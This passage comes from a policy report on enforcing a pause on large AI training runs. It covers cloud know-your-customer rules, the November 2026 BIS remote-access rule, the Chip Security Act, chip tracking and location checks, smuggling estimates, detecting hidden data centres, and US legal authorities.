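Suppose one customer rents 2.5 million H100-hours from each of two providers and 2.2 million from a third. At the earlier figure of 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour, the estimates are 3.6 × 10^24, 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each is well under the limit, but their total of about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds it.

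The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the customer trains in the faster 8-bit arithmetic, the same 7.2 million hours could yield 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If half the hours were spent serving users, the training run was half as large as estimated from the bills. An estimate over the limit is therefore a reason to question the customer, but the government would need the customer's own logs to determine whether the run exceeded the limit.

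Providers would report each customer above the trigger to a government agency every month, and very large reservations immediately. Each report would give the site, the chip type, the hours and an identifier for the customer's ultimate owner, so that the agency could add up the use across all of one owner's accounts, even those under different names. Providers would not need to see one another's reports.

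A provider would refuse customers who will not identify themselves. It can cut off an existing customer within minutes, but cutting off the wrong one could take a hospital's computer system offline. The law should therefore normally leave that decision to the agency and give the customer a quick appeal. The provider should also preserve the customer's stored files, because closing the account could otherwise destroy the best evidence of what the customer had trained.

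### What a provider can tell about the work

Some providers sell a complete training service, in which the customer uploads data and the provider's software runs the training. These providers can read the model's size and the number of training tokens from their own logs. Others rent out bare machines. The customer installs all the software and may encrypt the disks, so the provider can see only how many chips are used and for how long, how much power they draw, how they are networked, and how much data goes in and out.

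Those measurements are often enough to identify a large training run. Thousands of chips work in step, so power use stays high day and night, with brief dips when the program saves a copy of the model. A public service's power use rises and falls over the day, and the service constantly exchanges small messages with the outside world. If 4,000 chips ran at full load for ten weeks with hardly any outside traffic, they were probably training a model.

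The provider still could not tell how many parameters the model had, or whether the customer had started from a downloaded model. A long scientific simulation might look much the same as training. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it looks like inference. A customer could also generate fake traffic to disguise its work, though it would have to pay for the extra chip time. Contracts commonly restrict a provider's access to customers' data, which is one reason hospitals and banks are willing to use the cloud.

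### The 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

The United States has considered know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write them. His concern was foreign hackers who rented American servers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 extended the planned rules to cover the training of large AI models, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

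Under the proposal, American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. These checks would have applied regardless of size. If a provider knew that a foreign customer's rental could result in a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks, it would have had to report the transaction within 15 days. The department could also have barred or restricted accounts from particular countries or customers.

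BIS appears never to have issued a final version, although Trump's 2021 order remained in force after Biden's ended. The proposal would have done little about Tarn anyway, because the cloud firm would have stopped asking questions once it decided that the customer was American.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that US export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

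Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access the way it controls shipments. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American* (2026) reported that Lawler told Congress the existing rules let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have voted on it, and the bill will lapse in January unless the Senate does. It too is about foreign users, so it would not give the government a list of American tenants.

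### Megaspeed and Kimi K3

Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. American authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips into China. Diverting the chips would break export law whoever used them, but BIS used to interpret the export rules as not covering the rental of computing power.

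According to a timeline published by the Commerce and Justice Departments and reported by ABC News, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who used to run it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia.

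*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $40,000 each, that would buy 300,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. Nvidia knew who had bought the chips, but investigators needed Megaspeed's customer records to find out who was using them.

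The other case concerns a finished model. The White House has said that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on chips it rented in Thailand. If so, no chip had to enter China, and a search for smuggled hardware would have found nothing.

Moonshot could rent chips in Thailand that someone else had bought, but a supplier would have needed a licence to sell them to Moonshot itself. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even when the company buys them abroad. BIS confirmed this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* (2026).

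### The rule of November 2026

BIS had begun to ask about remote users in January, when it relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It required exporters to identify their customers' remote end users in certain countries (Mayer Brown, 2026). Its Federal Register notice also made approval depend on the recipient's security procedures. By February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) was telling data centres that the government expected them to vet their customers in exchange for access to controlled chips.

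The general rule came on 16 November, a few days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it alongside the department, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS issued the 132-page rule without the usual prior comment period. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

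Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "AI". Its "advanced SI models" include today's large models, and SI is unrelated to superintelligence as the Sanders-Casar bill defines it.

Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a group of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will consider applications case by case.

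Under their text, these restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, although Johnson described them as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries. A data centre in Norway that serves a Chinese developer can therefore need a licence. "Knowledge" in export law also includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from deliberate ignorance, so an exporter gains little by not asking who the customer is.

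"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 16,000 on this measure, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, or some 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At the usual efficiency, 750 H100s take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the same threshold would also suit a domestic rule built around the Sanders-Casar limit.

The BIS threshold is less effective against smaller training runs. Moonshot reported that an earlier model, Kimi K2, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A tenant just below the threshold could repeat that run in under four months.

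Officials apply the threshold to a single data centre or to linked ones together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that linked data centres share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Putting American chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

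The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts providing that much computing power to a covered company, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Chips already in transit may qualify for a 30-day grace period. Some operators may hesitate to come forward because the rule also makes what Morrison Foerster call "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals of this kind were legal.

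BIS requires exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies with such ties must identify the end users. Export regulations already require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years and give them to BIS on request. An operator will probably need each large customer's ownership chart and contract, and a record of the capacity it supplies. Because the threshold is based on capacity rather than hours of use, these records could show that a customer had access to 5,000 chips but not how large a model it trained.

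Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for viewers, need no licence under this control. That exemption will be awkward to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and train language models. ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, does both, and its recommender systems are enormous. A provider of bare machines would largely have to rely on the customer to say which it was doing.

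A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A government enforcing a moratorium could use those reports to start a list of American-owned chips in the five countries. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

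The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, and it formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The cancellation removes the export category for the parameters of advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster.

The rule's largest omission is data centres in the United States. The text refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Selling an American chip to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, even if a Chinese developer then rents it. The table compares the rule with the abandoned 2024 proposal.

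| Rental | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, Ohio | Not covered | Not covered |
| American developer, Malaysian provider | Not covered | Seller may need a licence for the chips, but the tenant's identity does not trigger it |
| Chinese developer, Virginia | Provider checks identity | Not covered |
| Chinese developer, Thai provider | Covered only if it resells American cloud services | Licence needed above about 750 H100s |

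Neither would identify an American developer that broke a moratorium at home, which is the case that matters most for the Sanders-Casar pause. Congress or an agency with suitable powers could reuse much of the November rule, including its threshold and the duty to find out who is behind the named customer, but would have to drop its nationality test.

### Splitting, fronts and resale

A tenant can divide its work among several providers and stay under the trigger at each. Under the November rule, a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres, if none of them had other customers from the listed countries. Slow connections between the sites would badly hamper a single training run. But generating synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning is easy to split up, because each chip can work on its own share. A domestic rule that adds up chip-hours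 by ultimate owner would catch this, if the named owner was the real one.

A company like Fenwick exists to get a false name into the files. BIS and the Treasury's financial crime unit warned in May 2023 that illicit buyers use layers of shell companies in several countries, according to Kharon, a firm that sells compliance data. In later guidance on AI chips, BIS told exporters to treat opaque ownership as a possible sign of evasion. Computing providers have some evidence that a bank lacks. If Fenwick's users log in from Tarn's office network, or with security keys that Tarn used on an earlier account, the provider can connect the two companies without ownership documents.

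Resale is harder to police because every reseller must also do the checks properly. Online marketplaces already let owners rent out idle chips by the hour, and some sellers are very small. The law could forbid anyone to sublet more than a set number of chip-hours without passing the final customer's identity up the chain to the original provider. It could also require the original provider to cut off a reseller that refuses. The agency should test the checks by having its staff rent chips through invented companies, because the customers the rule is meant to find will otherwise go to the providers with the laxest checks.

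None of this helps with a tenant who rents honestly and then lets someone else use the machines. A company with a legitimate contract for 10,000 chips could lend a former colleague a tenth of them every night. The bill would look the same, so the agency would have to rely on the company's job logs or on an employee who reported it.

### Privacy and cost

Cloud companies have reason to dislike rules of this kind. The 2024 proposal would have made them check every foreign customer, however small, and those customers could have moved to providers with looser checks. Checking only large customers would address most of the complaint about cost. If a thorough check cost $5,000, it would add less than half a per cent to a bill of $1.4 million, and customers with smaller bills would not be checked.

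The worry about losing business is more serious. A foreign bank may prefer a European provider to one that sends monthly reports to the US government, even if the reports contain only the bank's name and chip-hours. Until other governments adopt the same rule, American providers would be at a disadvantage, and some of the computing that the government needs to monitor to enforce a moratorium could move abroad.

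Customers' privacy depends mostly on what information the provider sends to the agency. The agency needs names, owners, sites and hours to add up a customer's use, but not the customer's data. The law could require a court order before any official looked at that data. Identity documents could stay with the provider, though thousands of passport scans held at dozens of companies would still be a target for thieves.

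As with a registry, this answer is less reassuring if the legal limit falls and the trigger falls with it. Renting the computing power for a tenth of 10^24 FLOP costs about $140,000, so a trigger at that level would cover many start-ups and university groups. Under the draft treaty, monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP. A tenth of that costs about $1,400 to rent, and a KYC rule with that trigger would collect the names of students and hobbyists.

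## Detecting chips and data centres that were not declared

A chip registry and customer checks at cloud providers both depend on people filling in forms. Someone who buys 5,000 chips through a front company, installs them in an old warehouse and files nothing will appear in neither. To find that person, the government needs other evidence, such as the chip factory's output or the warehouse's electricity bill.

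### Comparing chips made with chips declared

Many buildings could hide a cluster, but only a few companies make AI chips. Partly for that reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. Inspectors would subtract the declared and scrapped chips from the number made to find how many are unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation with uranium and plutonium and call it a material balance.

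If factories have made a million H100s, and declarations and scrapping records cover all but 2 per cent of them, 20,000 chips are unaccounted for. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could do about 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half, 10^25 in about two weeks and 10^26 in just under five months. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take less than five days.

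A 2 per cent gap doesn't prove that anyone has hidden chips, because ordinary bookkeeping errors can be larger. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips after finding that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents that did not exist, around 5 per cent of the total.

In principle, chips are much easier to count than plutonium. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium dissolved in acid, which inspectors can measure only to within about 1 per cent. At the largest plants, that error amounts to several bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Chips can be counted one by one and have serial numbers, so a good registry could bring the number unaccounted for close to zero. It would also show who last held each missing chip. If 15,000 of 20,000 missing chips had gone to the same distributor,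 investigators could start with that distributor.

The factory's figures need checking too. A wafer holds roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, some of them faulty. If 80 per cent work but the factory reports 78.4 per cent, it can hide about 20,000 chips for every million it declares. Inspectors could catch this by asking memory makers how much they sold. Each H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC doesn't make, so 20,000 hidden chips would need 100,000 stacks from other companies.

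The balance has to be kept up to date because output is growing fast. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Losing track of 2 per cent of them would leave 16,000 chips missing, with the combined computing power of about 40,000 H100s. The method does not work where inspectors cannot see the factory's records, as with Huawei's chips in China.

### How many chips have been smuggled

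The best evidence on how many chips can disappear comes from smuggling into China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated how many chips were smuggled there in 2024, using a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period up to the end of 2025. It adds up the diverted or missing chips that appear in indictments and investigative reporting, then estimates the true total, which is probably higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

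| Estimate | Period | Range | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, model | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | About 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | To end of 2025 | Not given | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, estimated total | To end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence) | 660,000 H100-equivalents |

Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide today because it is more recent and draws on more cases. Its range is wide, though, and the lower end is roughly the number already documented. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and a little over 3 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The full range is about 1.5 to 8 per cent of world sales, so the 2 per cent gap in the example above is realistic.

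Customs records offer a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $40,000 a chip, the difference would buy 80,000 H100s. Exporters may have under-reported the trade because American law forbids it, while importers had less reason to lie because Chinese law does not. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one recording where goods were made and the other where they were shipped next. The records also don't show which servers contained AI chips.

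China's unofficial supply includes chips rented abroad as well as smuggled chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that the two together make up almost half of the country's AI computing power.

These figures show how many chips get past export controls when the country receiving them is unwilling to enforce the controls. They probably overstate how many chips could be hidden in a country enforcing its own moratorium, where the police, the tax office and the electricity company would all help the inspectors.

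### Timing a chip's replies

For chips abroad, the remedy with the most support in Congress is location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. In the most discussed version, a trusted server has the chip sign a random number with its factory key, as an inspector would on site, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × time ÷ 2

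Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. A server in Singapore gets a signed reply after 6 milliseconds. Light covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is at most

300,000 × 0.006 ÷ 2 = 900 km

from the server. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. If a smuggler had taken it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would have needed at least 17 milliseconds. It would really take longer, because light is about a third slower in glass fibre and cables don't run straight.

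Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. A busy network can therefore make an honest owner's chip look too far away, but no delay can make a distant chip look close. The server can reduce false alarms by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, and using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. This is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not to distinguish between neighbouring buildings in Johor.

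According to Scher and Thiergart, the main security problem is protecting the chip's key. A smuggler who extracted it could install it in a cheap computer in Johor, which would answer every test while the chip trained models in Shenzhen. Extracting thousands of keys would be much harder than forging thousands of invoices, but a state would have the resources to try. A simpler tactic is to disconnect the chip. Training doesn't need an internet connection, so the check is useful only if somebody visits the site when a chip stops answering.

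### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such checks on American AI chips abroad. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export, according to congress.wiki. Later versions allow more time and have looser requirements.

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for inclusion in the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which includes every country under an American arms embargo.

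The department can choose the mechanism and set different rules for different regions and companies. It may accept periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, or regular statements from a company with an American headquarters that all its chips are accounted for. It may accept the timing test, or anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. A company could therefore satisfy the act without any tracking software.

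Huizenga's version also allows the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to demand the information it needs for this from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips. That would amount to an international chip registry, but the department would not have to create one. The department could also decide whether companies must report a chip that fails its check, whereas the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March made those reports compulsory.

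*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out that the bill calls its audits "periodic", not random, so a smuggler could learn the schedule and bring the chips back for the day. Rehman also calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, because the department has two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

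In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

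A more technical worry is that attackers could use the mechanism against the chips' owners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American government agencies and infrastructure companies use the same chips, so a flaw could reveal where those chips are or let an attacker disable them. Huizenga's version partly addresses this, because it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, any change to the hardware, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's security.

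The act is close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it includes chip-tracking requirements and that the House could vote the same week. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Congress was on track to pass it within days. Lawmakers had rallied behind the chip measures after questioning Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive, about Megaspeed. If the negotiators kept Huizenga's deadlines and the president signs the bill this month, the first checks would become compulsory by December 2027.

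The act would give little direct help to a government enforcing a moratorium at home, because Huizenga's version expressly excludes chips in the United States. But once Nvidia has written and tested software for chips abroad to comply with the act, Congress could extend the requirement to domestic chips without waiting for new technology.

### Electricity, heat and satellite images

A missing chip still needs power, even if it never responds to a server. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, as before, a training run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 9.7 gigawatt-hours, however many chips share the work. That is roughly what 900 American homes use in a year. A larger cluster uses this energy in less time, so its power demand is higher and more conspicuous.

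| Hidden H100s | Power, with cooling | Average American homes using as much | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 12,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 120,000 | 3 days |

Utilities already have records that would reveal the larger sites, because a new 140-megawatt connection takes years of planning and usually requires a new substation. Meter readings would also show the steady day-and-night demand typical of training, though cold stores and bitcoin mines can have the same pattern.

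A site's power draw gives only a rough idea of its computing capacity. A site that draws 28 megawatts might contain 20,000 H100s, or it could run 14,000 Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each with cooling, equal to about 35,000 H100s. An evader can avoid the utility by using gas generators, although the fuel also leaves records.

Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, which the data centre must remove. Removing 28 megawatts of heat by evaporation takes about 1,000 tonnes of water a day, enough to stand out on a water bill. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, use almost no water, but they need long rows of fans outdoors. Epoch AI uses satellite pictures of such equipment to estimate the capacity of known data centres.

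Infrared cameras can measure the heat a data centre gives off. If 28 megawatts left through a roof of 10,000 square metres, each square metre would give off 2,800 watts, nearly three times the strength of the midday sun. A 1.4-megawatt cluster in the same building would give off only 140 watts per square metre, and ordinary factories can look much the same. The thermal sensors on America's Landsat satellites record the ground in squares 100 metres wide, so a small data centre blends in with its surroundings. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in 2023 that could make out details about 3.5 metres across, but its camera failed within months.

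An evader can defeat most of these methods by hiding chips at a site that already uses a lot of power, such as a former aluminium smelter. A declared data centre would hide them even better, because adding 5,000 chips to a site with 50,000 raises its power use by only a tenth, and the operator can blame the increase on hot weather or busier customers.

### Inspectors, informants and intelligence

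Inspectors have to enter the building to find those 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, then install cameras to make sure nobody removes any.

They don't need to check every chip to catch a false declaration. If an owner has sold a fraction f of the chips on its list, and inspectors ask to see n of them at random, then

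chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2 per cent of an owner's declared chips are missing, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the owner declared ten thousand chips or a million. The owner could cheat by moving chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so inspectors should arrive at short notice, visit several sites at once and test each chip's key. Sampling a list can't reveal chips that were never on it, so inspectors also have to walk through the halls and compare the racks with the floor plan.

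Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. The smuggling cases support this view, since many investigations and news stories begin with someone who talked. The risk to an evader grows quickly with the number of people involved. If 20 people know about a hidden cluster and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that they all stay silent that year is 36 per cent. With 100 people, it is 0.6 per cent. These figures depend on each person deciding independently, which is plausible for technicians at a company but much less plausible for staff on a military project that screens them and threatens their families.

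To find a secret project run by a state, the government would depend more on its intelligence agencies. They can intercept communications, recruit insiders and trace purchases that inspectors never see. Their record with secret nuclear sites is mixed. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom in September 2009, before it started operating. In Syria, American analysts had satellite pictures of a building in the desert for years, but could not confirm that it was a nuclear reactor until 2007, when they saw photographs taken inside it. A data centre looks even more ordinary from above. Agencies can also be confidently wrong, as they were about Iraq's weapons in 2002, and they may refuse to tell a court how they got their information.

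### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In 2021 China tried to shut down a large domestic computing industry, Bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised machines that make trillions of guesses a second, and the network pays whoever guesses correctly. The government announced a crackdown in May, provinces ordered mines to close over the following weeks, and in September the central government banned mining nationwide.

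The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks where miners are. Its figures come from mining pools, in which miners combine their guesses and share the rewards. The pools can see the internet addresses their members connect from. On that measure, China had about three-quarters of the world's mining power in September 2019, 44 per cent in May 2021 and none in July and August 2021. Its share was 22 per cent in September, second only to the United States, and still 21 per cent in January 2022.

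Much of the shutdown was real. The whole network's computing power, which anyone can estimate from how quickly miners find correct answers, fell by more than a third in June 2021. But Cambridge thought it likely that many Chinese miners had never stopped. They had probably routed their connections through foreign servers during the summer, then become less careful. Underground miners also split their machines among small sites and bought electricity directly from off-grid sources, such as small hydroelectric dams. When officials in Jiangsu province traced mining addresses that autumn, about a fifth belonged to public bodies, including universities. Reuters reported in November 2025 that an industry index put China's share of mining at 14 per cent, the third largest in the world.

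In September 2021 China's miners had a combined speed of about 30 billion billion guesses a second. Even with the most efficient machines of the day, that took some 900 megawatts, enough to run about 650,000 H100s. The government had tight control over its power companies but failed to stop the mining, or perhaps local officials preferred to keep selling the electricity.

An AI developer would find it harder to copy the cryptocurrency miners' methods. Mining machines work independently, so 20 of them earn as much in a barn as in a large hall, and they can stop when hydropower runs short. Chips that train a model together need fast connections and a steady supply of power. They also cost far more than mining machines, come from fewer suppliers and need skilled engineers. A miner earns money from the first day, while a developer gets very little value from a half-finished training run.

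AI would be harder to police than Bitcoin mining in other ways. Bitcoin's total computing power is public, so anyone could see how much had gone offline, but nobody can measure the world's AI training this way. Miners have to stay in touch with a pool, which is how officials traced them, but a cluster can train a model without sending anything out. A mining machine can only mine, while the owner of an AI cluster can say that it serves customers, which may be true for most of the day. A mine also has to keep running to make money, whereas a training run ends, and the owner can then copy the model onto a few disks and sell the chips.

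### Whether a large training run could stay hidden

Frontier training runs are the easiest to detect. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP in three months would take about 320,000 H100s. The chips would cost nearly $13 billion and draw 450 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Building and running the site would take many hundreds of people. A private company could not hide a site like this from its own government, and even a state would have trouble hiding it from a rival's satellites.

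Better algorithms weaken this argument every year. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model of the same ability would take about 4,000 H100s after four years, drawing under 6 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. An evader could use chips hidden at the start of the halt, since earlier generations stay in use for frontier training for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Research restrictions like those in the draft treaty would slow the fall in the compute needed.

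Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, creates a different problem. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange is about 200 gigabytes and takes 27 minutes on a business internet line of one gigabit a second, so a run of many thousands of steps would be too slow to be practical. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site works alone for about 500 steps before comparing results. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites exchange data every 83 minutes, and the same line is fast enough. The researchers tested DiLoCo on models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters, and it may be less efficient at larger sizes.

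Scher and Thiergart expect evaders to spread training across smaller sites once a ban makes large ones risky. They warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. But an evader with twenty sites needs twenty buildings and twenty sets of staff, any of whom might talk, and investigators who find one site can use the regular traffic between them to trace the others.

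A government could therefore be fairly confident of finding a secret run of 10^26 FLOP or more on its own territory, at least in the first few years of a halt. A run of that size on 20,000 chips would need 28 megawatts for nearly five months. But 1,000 H100s drawing 1.4 megawatts could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty, in a month. The building would not attract attention, so the government would have to notice that 1,000 chips were missing from its records.

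## Legal powers to demand information and order a halt

An inspector who suspects that a warehouse holds 1,000 unregistered chips needs a legal right to enter it, and an official who wants a developer's training logs needs a law requiring the developer to hand them over. Ordering the developer to stop training takes a separate power. The US government can already demand a lot of information from companies, but it has no clear power to stop an American company from training a model in an American data centre.

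| Authority | Can officials demand information? | Can they order a stop? | Does it reach purely domestic training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes | No | Yes, for information |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Only to support its orders | Perhaps, by redirecting chips | Perhaps, but nobody has tried |
| Export control law | Yes, about controlled items | Yes, for exports and releases to foreigners | No, unless foreign nationals take part |
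| Emergency economic powers | Yes, about covered dealings | Yes, for dealings with a foreign interest | Almost certainly not |
| New act of Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, the law behind the abandoned reporting scheme of 2023 to 2025, provides the best existing power to demand information. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", whether or not a company exports anything. LawAI's 2024 legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the act first among existing laws that might help the government track or license advanced AI. In theory, officials could use section 705 to ask about both chips and training runs.

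The Commerce Department has mostly used the section for one-off surveys of defence industries, so the Biden administration's open-ended reporting duty was unusual. Some critics argued that the act is about producing things, not restricting them. LawAI found that argument weak, and nobody had sued by the time it wrote. The information must also serve "national defense", but the statutory definition, which the Mercatus Center quotes, includes homeland security and energy production.

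Title I of the same act is the closest existing law to a domestic stop order. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. LawAI describes two ways to turn this into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or it could order the other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. No president had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the pandemic officials got more masks and ventilators made by using a related power to decide the order in which companies fill contracts. The objection that the act is about production, which is weak against a questionnaire, is much stronger against an order to leave chips idle.

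Section 708 could help if the companies were willing to stop. Competitors who agree to slow down risk an antitrust suit, but this section protects them if the president approves the agreement. LawAI mentions agreements to pause or pace larger training runs as a possible use. Such an agreement would not bind a company that refused to sign.

Most of the act is also temporary. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so a registry or reporting scheme based on the act would depend on Congress continuing to renew it.

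### Export controls and emergency economic powers

Export control law lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence before anyone sends a controlled item abroad or moves it between foreign countries. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. BIS can act within hours by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. BIS has often used these letters to block sales of chipmaking equipment and semiconductors to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

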